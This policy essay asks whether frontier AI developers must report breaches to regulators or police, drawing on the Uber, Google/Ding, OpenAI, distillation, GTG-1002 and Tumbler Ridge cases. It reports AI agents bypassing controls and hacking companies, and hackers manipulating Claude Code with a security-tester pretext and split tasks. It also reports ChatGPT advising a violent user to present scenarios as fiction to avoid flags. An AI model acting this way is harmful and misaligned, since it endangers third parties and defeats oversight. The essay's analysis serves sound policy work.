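# Should AI developers have to report security breaches to a regulator, or only to the police?

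## What a report to a regulator does and what a report to the police does

Legislators in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have been deciding whether companies that build the most capable AI models must report security failures to the government, and to which part of it. These companies, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are usually called frontier developers. American statutes mostly set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developers' most valuable asset is their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it.

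There are roughly four views. Some people want companies to have to report breaches to a regulator, meaning a public body with continuing authority over a company's conduct, because a regulator can make the company fix what failed. Others would leave the matter to police and prosecutors, who treat a breached company as a victim. A third group wants companies to report to both, since catching the attacker and fixing the security failure are different jobs. Others prefer that companies warn one another voluntarily, because they think people disclose more when nobody can punish them for it.

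### The developer as victim, witness or suspect

The simplest event to report is a theft, in which an outsider or an employee accesses the company's systems without permission and copies the model weights or other secrets. The developer is the victim. In a case of misuse, a user asks the model for help committing or preparing some harm, and the developer finds the exchange in its records. Here the developer is closer to a witness, because nobody has attacked the company.

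A developer's own model can also carry out an intrusion, in which case the developer may be the responsible party. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, described two cases in a September 2026 explainer. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had bypassed internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to CNA, the Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer-crime statutes and argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

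A developer's role in an incident affects whom it would prefer to tell. If its model weights are stolen, it risks little by calling the police, who will investigate someone else, whereas a regulator would ask how the intruder reached the weights. If someone misuses its model, the police will again be interested in the user, while a regulator would ask about the model's safeguards. If the developer's own model carried out the break-in, calling the police may amount to naming itself as a suspect, and reporting to a regulator would be uncomfortable too. Under a purely voluntary system, developers would probably be least willing to report this last kind of incident. OpenAI and Anthropic did speak publicly about theirs, so the incentive to stay silent isn't decisive, but it is a reason to want some sort of reporting duty, whether to a regulator or to the police.

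### What each recipient can do

The FBI, the federal police agency that investigates computer crime, promises in its guidance for companies to treat the company as a victim, leave its servers in place and keep its information from regulators and the media. A second FBI leaflet says agents can use a report to match the intrusion to patterns from other attacks, work with foreign police to locate stolen data, support indictments, and seize or disrupt the attacker's infrastructure. A guide from the NACD, an association of American corporate directors, gives companies another reason to report. It says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, has said it will look more favourably on a company that reported to law enforcement and cooperated.

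FBI officials told a meeting of lawyers that in 2025 they froze nearly $680 million for fraud victims, with a success rate of 58%, according to the National Law Review. That record is probably a poor guide to cases of stolen model weights, because a bank can freeze a transfer, but someone who steals a file can make another copy before anyone reports the theft. The FBI also cautions that it does not repair or restore networks and that its response times vary. Its work is aimed at the offender, and even a conviction does not improve the company's defences.

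A regulator looks first at the company that was breached. Depending on its statute, it can demand documents and testimony, order changes, compare the company's failure with what it knows about other companies, and warn the rest of the industry. It does not need proof of a crime to do any of this.

*United States v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) describes a breach at the ride-hailing company Uber that both a regulator and law enforcement dealt with. In October 2016, while the FTC was investigating Uber over a 2014 breach, hackers found access keys in Uber's private code repository and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about the company's data practices, but he and his colleagues told no federal official about the new breach. They tracked down the hackers, paid them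 $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the break-in as legitimate security research. A new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public.

The FTC then revised its complaint, withdrew its acceptance of the settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with additional reporting obligations. Federal prosecutors charged Sullivan and one of the hackers, who pleaded guilty in 2019. The jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction, for impeding the FTC's investigation, and misprision of felony, for hiding the hackers' crime from the authorities. The appeals court upheld both convictions, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June records that the justices declined to hear the case. Uber received a stricter settlement even though it was the hackers' victim, but the concealment makes it hard to say how much of that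 strictness the breach alone would have brought.

Requiring companies to report breaches to a regulator may make them more careful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by the RAND researchers Wei and Heim (2025), is the best general survey of the subject and covers reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. It cites a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that where companies had to notify the state's attorney general of cybersecurity incidents, consumers filed on average 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft, perhaps because the duty discouraged careless practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This is decent evidence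 that a duty to report can change conduct and that its wording matters, but it concerns personal data and relies on consumer complaints, which nobody files when a rival state copies a model.

Wei and Heim point out that an agency may avoid asking for reports if it fears that they will reflect badly on its own performance. People who argue for reporting to a regulator tend to overlook this weakness.

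### What American law already requires

A company generally does not have to report a crime it has suffered, even though Sullivan was convicted of misprision. The U.S. Code's *Misprision of felony* provision applies to a person who knows of a federal felony, conceals it and does not promptly tell a judge or another "person in civil or military authority". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Misprision of Felony*, states that "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime." Prosecutors must also prove an affirmative act of concealment. Sullivan's non-disclosure agreement, which left out the fact that the hackers had downloaded data, is a fair example. The law firm Knobbe Martens likewise advises that private companies have traditionally had no obligation to report crimes to law enforcement.

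The limit is firmer in some places than in others. In 2007 the appeals court for most of New England let a guilty plea stand without proof of an act of concealment (*First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand*, 2008). The statute also does not single out the police, so a company that told a regulator could argue that it had told a civil authority.

As of mid-September 2026, according to CNA, no federal statute specifically targeted companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and no reporting system generally required them to disclose dangerous model behaviour when they discovered it. The existing rules are older, and each has its own triggers.

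To see how much those rules miss, suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights but hurts nobody and takes no personal data. This *example theft* is a hard test for any set of reporting rules because it could be among the worst losses a developer can suffer, yet it has few of the features that normally trigger a duty to report. The intruder has almost certainly committed a felony. The Ninth Circuit called the use of stolen credentials to enter private servers a typical violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. The FBI could therefore investigate if someone reported the theft to it.

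Unless one of the newer state AI laws applies, a privately held developer that keeps quiet about a theft may well break no reporting duty. All fifty states have breach-notification laws, but these apply only when personal data is exposed. Securities rules cover only public companies, and only incidents that matter to investors. The FTC could pursue a developer that had misrepresented its security, but it would first have to learn of the theft.

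### Reporting, sharing and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the developers' industry body, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. In incident response, the developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

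The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats of unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. After the example theft, the victim could tell the other five how the intruder got in, and they could check their own systems the same day, which would be very useful. But nothing obliges the victim to do so, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments. In *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety, found the details of the agreement's implementation unclear. In its brief, the Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the scheme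 with concrete security improvements, but does not name any.

The Forum would also leave near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, mostly to voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty would make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones and make companies wary of sharing early warnings. Its members are the companies that would have to file, which gives them a reason to prefer narrow duties. Still, Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems in other industries also tend to be voluntary. They also explain why near misses are worth collecting. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a system that collected only reports of disasters would provide few cases to learn from.

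Voluntary reporting seems to work better in some industries than in others. In American aviation, NASA collects safety reports for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and removes the names. With certain exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. NASA has received over two million of them since 1975. The railways copied the arrangement, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that voluntary reporting would work as well in AI as in aviation, because AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to disclose technical details, and because the labour unions that help run some of the aviation programmes hardly exist in AI.

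### Five questions for any reporting rule

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has turned into harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what happens afterwards. Their framework needs some adjustment here because it covers harm that AI systems cause to people's safety or rights, and leaves out attacks on the systems themselves, such as the example theft. The non-regulators in the study are bodies like NASA that collect reports to learn from them, while police, who are not regulators either, collect reports to catch people. Five questions that account for these differences show what matters in a particular incident or law.

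1. **Who hears of it?** This covers both the recipient and whether the company had any choice. "Both" need not mean two filings. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the agency responsible. Cybersecurity went the other way, with 22 federal agencies and at least 45 reporting requirements.
2. **How fast?** The seven dimensions do not include speed, but both Wei and Heim and the Forum discuss it. The Forum warns that a short deadline yields unreliable reports if the form assumes a finished investigation. Wei and Heim suggest a way round this for severe incidents: a brief notice soon after discovery, which the company can amend later.
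3. **Who else may see the report?** A description of how an intruder reached the weights is useful to other developers and to the next intruder. Public-records exemptions, which keep a report out of reach of freedom-of-information requests, matter for this reason.
4. **What may the recipient do with it?** Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, since the prospect of a fine discourages candour. Some laws respond with a use restriction, a bar on turning a report against the company that filed it.
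5. **Does the recipient have the staff to act?** This is not one of the seven dimensions either. The Forum's brief makes the point that a duty to report does not by itself create any capacity to respond. An agency that learns of the example theft on a Friday night needs someone on duty who knows what model weights are and whom to call.

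## Two thefts of AI company secrets, and who was told

Google and OpenAI both had secrets stolen in 2022 and 2023. Google worked with the FBI, and the case ended in a criminal trial. OpenAI told its employees but not law enforcement. As far as the public record shows, the thieves took technical information and not model weights, so neither case exactly matches the example theft. They still help show whether developers will go to the police when no law requires it, and what they get if they do.

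### How Google caught Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but Ding evaded detection by copying the contents of files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

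Google caught him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently did not check his earlier uploads at that point. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

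On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented to investors in Beijing as chief executive of Zhisuan. It cut off his access, searched its logs and found the year of uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A week later it searched his cloud accounts. Neither indictment gives the date Google contacted the FBI. If Google called only after finding all the uploads, the FBI obtained a search warrant within eight days of the first call.

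This part of the case shows the FBI's strengths. Google had already collected Ding's work laptop and phone, but it had no power to enter his home and seize his personal devices. Few regulators could have done that either, and certainly not within days.

### What the prosecution achieved

On 5 March 2024, a grand jury charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). In February 2025, prosecutors widened the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A trial jury took three hours to convict him of all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

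Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he reasoned that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the government, and that later in 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which is not the same as wanting to help it. The theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) describes an earlier order in which Chhabria found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

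Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. That was still more than the standard range for the offence, which was zero to six months according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

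The government also used the investigation against people whom American courts were unlikely to reach. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding's lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct, so the sanctions probably matter more as a warning to other investors.

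Calling the FBI did Google very little harm. It faced no charges, and it said it was grateful to the jury. The investigation also produced a detailed public account of how an insider can steal from an AI company, which is more than most victims of corporate theft publish. The case looks weaker as a deterrent. Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. He received less than a year in prison, 32 months after the search of his home. The defence argued that the publicity and the end of his career would deter others anyway. That may be true of engineers who hope to keep working in America, but it would hardly worry a foreign intelligence service.

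### What the prosecution left out

The case did not lead to any official finding on whether Google's security was good enough. Prosecutors instead had to persuade the jury that Google had taken reasonable measures to keep its documents secret, because a document counts as a trade secret only if its owner has done so. The indictments therefore list Google's guards, cameras, badge readers, access limits and staff training at some length.

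The criticism of Google came from Ding's lawyers. In closing arguments, they said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. "No one seemed to know what the system was," one of the lawyers said of the company's confidentiality ratings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The lawyers had an obvious motive for saying so, and the jury rejected their argument. But "reasonable measures" is a low standard, which a company can meet and still take nineteen months to notice that an engineer is using a note-taking application to steal its chip designs.

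A regulator would have had no stake in showing that Google's measures were reasonable. It could have asked why the monitoring system missed the PDFs, why so many people had access, and why the investigator who caught Ding on 8 December took his word. It could then have checked six months later what Google had changed. Google may well have fixed these problems itself, since it had strong commercial reasons to, but no public authority has confirmed that it did.

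The public record of the case also includes no official warning to other developers. The FBI may have briefed some of them privately, but the rest could not have read about the trick with the Notes application until the court unsealed the indictment in March 2024, more than two months after Google found the uploads. Secrecy made sense before the arrest, because a warning that leaked could have tipped Ding off. A regulator that wants to alert the industry quickly may therefore have to wait for the police, and a reporting law should settle in advance which of them decides. The Commerce Department took part in the investigation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, but its role was to enforce export rules, not to examine Google's defences.

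### Why OpenAI told nobody outside

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023. The public found out in July 2024, after two people familiar with the incident described it anonymously to the New York Times. The Star also ran the Times report, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

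The two people also said that the executives saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement body.

The first reason closely follows the law of the time. OpenAI was also privately held, so its silence was probably legal. The second reason is weaker. OpenAI's executives may have been right about who the hacker was, but they used their own guess as a reason not to consult the FBI, which is better than a private company at working out who is behind an intrusion.

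In their defence, OpenAI's executives do not seem to have been alone at the time in seeing the loss of AI secrets as a limited danger. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society. She was speaking only of Anthropic's own technology, and she acknowledged that a theft might help a bad actor later on.

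Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, disagreed. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports a podcast interview in which he said he had found security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithms. He said the personnel department gave him a formal warning after he raised these concerns, and NDTV quotes him as saying that the board had "hassled leadership about security".

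OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He says the company told him it was for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers, but also made it explicit that the memo was a major factor. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

It is hard to know who is right, but it doesn't matter much for the question of reporting. OpenAI had lost some messages to a lone hacker, and Aschenbrenner's complaint made the breach more significant because his job concerned serious risks and he was telling the board that a capable state could take the weights as well. The board had the memo and apparently pressed the executives about it, but nobody independent of the company could find out whether the claim was true.

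### What a regulator could have done in 2023

If OpenAI had been required to report the breach to a regulator with technical staff and the power to inspect, the regulator could have checked whether the messaging systems were really separate from those that held the models. It could also have checked whether the forum contained passwords or other details that would help with a second intrusion. It could have interviewed Aschenbrenner, asked for the company's evidence about the hacker and passed that evidence to the FBI. It could have told Google, Anthropic and others that an intruder had targeted employees' conversations, which companies often protect less carefully than code.

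A report to the FBI would have achieved some of this. Agents might have identified the hacker and tested the theory that no government was involved. But they would have had little reason to study how OpenAI stored its weights, because the hacker never reached them. The strongest case for a regulator in this episode is that the most worrying claim was about a theft that had not happened, so the police had no offender to look for.

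The United States had no such regulator in 2023, however. The FTC came closest, but intrusions into staff forums fall outside its usual work. An agency with no experience of AI developers could easily have filed the report without acting on it, and a description of OpenAI's weaknesses could then have been stolen from the agency as well. Whether the newer US state and EU laws would cover a breach like this depends on how they define an incident.

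### Will companies go to the police unprompted?

Google called the FBI and OpenAI didn't. The differences between their situations suggest when a company will call. Google knew who the thief was. He was setting up a business based on its designs, and he was still within reach of American police but about to leave the country. The FBI could act against him in ways Google couldn't. OpenAI had an unidentified intruder, no obvious way of getting anything back and, in its executives' view, no victims outside the company. It would have gained little from calling, and it would have risked questions and leaks.

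Two companies are too few to settle the matter. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, provides better evidence. From July 2022 the FBI secretly had access to the network of a ransomware group called Hive. When the FBI announced this in January 2023, its director at the time, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. This figure is unusually reliable because the FBI could see the victims from inside Hive's systems, whereas most estimates of unreported crime depend on asking victims whether they reported the crime.

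It is also striking because these victims had good reasons to call. They knew they had been attacked, since the criminals had sent them a demand, and the FBI was quietly handing out keys that unlocked the files. A company whose secrets have been copied has no locked files to recover and no outage to explain to customers, so it can more easily keep the loss secret. But Hive attacked schools, hospitals and many kinds of firms in many countries, and some of them may not have known whom to call. The few frontier developers have large security teams and deal regularly with the government, so they would probably report more often than Hive's victims did, but it would be rash to assume they would report nearly everything.

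Victims who don't report breaches usually fear bad publicity, lawsuits, regulators, or investigators disrupting the business, and doubt that the police can help. The FBI's promises of discretion address most of these fears, but the Hive figure suggests that such reassurance is not enough. Reporting to a regulator is also harder to justify if fear of regulators helps keep victims quiet. This is a serious objection to a voluntary system, but it matters less under a compulsory one, provided that the penalty for hiding a breach is clearly worse than the consequences of reporting it.

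### Copying a model by asking it questions

A developer can also lose some of a model's value without anyone breaking in. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This transfers some of the first model's abilities without copying its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with China.

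Anthropic told the public, and said it was also sharing technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and unnamed "relevant authorities". OpenAI told a committee that can hold hearings and propose laws but can't arrest anyone or inspect a company. Their readiness to speak is poor evidence that they would be as open about their own failures, because the accused were foreign competitors, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for restrictions it already supported on exports of advanced chips.

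Whether distillation is theft is a difficult legal question, and the accusation of fraud seems sounder. Federal trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false names looks a lot like misrepresentation. But the same law permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, and a distiller studies answers that the developer sells to anyone who pays. A prosecutor would also have to show, as in Ding's trial, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a model's answers are not secret.

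How the law classifies distillation matters less for a reporting rule than what the police or a regulator could do with a report. Police would have trouble reaching companies in China and would need to show that a particular person broke a specific law. A regulator could compare reports from several developers and notice that the same network of accounts was targeting all their models, though developers can do much of this among themselves. The rule would need a threshold, perhaps a number of exchanges or accounts, because distillation has no single moment of intrusion and can look similar to heavy use by an honest customer.

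Outsiders can also get access to a model that its developer has restricted. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors. This is less serious than a theft of weights, because a developer that finds such users can shut them out. But a rule that covered only stolen weights would not cover this kind of access, even though Anthropic restricted the model to control who could use it.

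## Police referrals for misuse, compared with banks' suspicious activity reports

When someone misuses a model, the developer usually holds the best evidence, because the conversations are on its servers. It can mostly choose whether to tell anyone. In 2025, Anthropic told the authorities about a group of hackers it linked to the Chinese state. That same year, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over violent conversations but did not tell the police, and the following February she killed eight people.

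Banks have much less choice than AI developers about whether to report a customer. Since the 1990s, American law has required them to report customers they suspect of crime, and both police and bank supervisors can read the reports.

### Anthropic and the hackers it called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running programs. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

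The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. They split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Its results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check them.

Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published a report on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. The report explains the hackers' method in some detail but does not name the victims or list technical clues, such as internet addresses, that other companies could search for. Anthropic gave those clues privately to partners, including other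 AI developers.

The report does not name the "relevant authorities" either, and Congress tried to find out who they were. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. A week later two senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), asked the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, when Anthropic had notified his office or another agency and which agencies were involved in the response. If Anthropic had been required to report to a named agency by a fixed deadline, the senators would have had little need to ask.

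Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, appeared before two House subcommittees on 17 December (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). One congressman wanted to thank the division of the Department of Homeland Security that had worked with Anthropic, but Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components. Another asked how much the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. He is a researcher and may have been the wrong person to ask. But he said that developers and the government needed stronger channels for sharing signs of misuse, and in a later written answer he urged Congress to set up formal ones.

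A third congressman, Seth Magaziner, asked why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to notice the attack, and why a request to look for a network's weaknesses had not raised an alarm at once. Graham replied that the hackers had hidden where they were connecting from and disguised what they were doing. These are the kind of questions a regulator asks, but here a politician was asking them three months late, with only five minutes to do so. Nobody at the hearing could inspect the monitoring system or check whether Anthropic's repairs worked.

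Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group it links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This is more than the law requires and has probably helped many victims, but the company still decides what is appropriate.

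### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooter

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer her to the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that, at the time, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

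According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, roughly a dozen employees looked at the conversations, and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that has campaigned against OpenAI over the case. It quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a police referral, and reports OpenAI's argument that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

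On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. DW reports that she then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second account and gave that to the police as well.

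No one can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had more than seven months to act on some violent conversations, but they might have concluded, as OpenAI did, that she wasn't planning anything. Unlike OpenAI, though, they could have compared the conversations with whatever else they knew about her. If a company waits until it can see an imminent plan in the chat, its reviewers have to make a judgement that needs information from outside the chat.

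The ban may even have made matters worse, because Van Rootselaar learned from it that someone had noticed her, while the people who could have visited her knew nothing. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* summarizes a September 2026 investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, which reported that she used her first account to discuss attacking a well-known shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that she would not be flagged again. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

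OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, says that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. Reviewers can also refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

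### What Canadian officials could get from OpenAI

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Ministers had expected concrete proposals but got none, according to Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*, and the justice minister warned that the government would make changes if the company didn't do so quickly.

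By the end of April, Solomon was more cautious. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, adding that the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. He complained that officials did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold". Earlier that month he had said the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, had access to all of OpenAI's safety protocols, but now he said the institute was still working out with the company what it would receive.

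The police had more success in getting information. An RCMP spokesman said in September that investigators had used every available legal process to get it, and that every company they had asked had complied. But evidence held by police doesn't necessarily reach policymakers. After the *Mother Jones* report, Solomon's office said he had not previously known of the conversations it described. The office also said that OpenAI was now in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call these measures sufficient.

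British Columbia's privacy commissioner, a regulator, tried a third approach by ordering OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI is entitled to do so, and the order may be too broad. Still, more than eight months after the shooting, the commissioner was in court over documents and the institute's review was, at last report, unfinished. A regulator with a clear statutory right to see referral policies could have asked for them before the shooting.

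Strickland (2026), in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, reported in July that the province was planning to sue OpenAI for failing to notify police. By late September the province, survivors and witnesses were suing the company for negligence. A lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to disclose how it decided not to notify police, but the claimants will be trying to show that it is liable for this attack, and they have no continuing role in checking its threshold for police referrals.

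### When an American company may hand over a conversation

The main American law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the messages' contents to anyone. It also restricts what other customer records they can give to a government agency. Police can compel disclosure with a warrant or, for some records, a lesser order. An AI regulator would be a government agency, like the FBI, so a developer could not avoid the Act by sending its users' conversations to the regulator instead of the police.

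The Act's emergency exception lets a company give a government body the relevant messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. OpenAI's old threshold closely resembles this exception. The looser threshold makes sense after Tumbler Ridge, but it brings the company closer to the exception's limits, because it is harder to argue that the police must know without delay when a user has named no target or time.

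The exception's wording also does not clearly cover reports sent directly to foreign police, such as the RCMP, because the Act defines a government body as an American federal, state or local one. A cautious company might go through the FBI first.

A company can also lawfully share messages with the user's consent, or where it needs to do so to protect its own rights and property, which may be how it would justify reporting hackers who abuse its service. It is unclear how far, if at all, the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with e-mail and rented computer storage in mind. Part of the Act protects stored data only if the company is not authorised to look at it for other purposes, and AI developers commonly reserve the right to do so.

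Some AI developers have written disclosure to police into their terms. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, a summary on a compliance website, Anthropic's 2026 policy permits it to send consumers' conversations to law enforcement on its own good-faith belief, without a court order. The policy reportedly excludes business accounts. If courts accept that users consented by signing up, the policy gives Anthropic more freedom to disclose than the emergency exception does.

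A law that required developers to search conversations for the police would raise a question under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. The amendment does not apply to a company that searches its records for its own reasons, but if the government requires the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment in this way to drug tests that federal rules encouraged railways to carry out, although it upheld the tests. If a court found a compelled search of private chats unreasonable, prosecutors could be unable to use the evidence.

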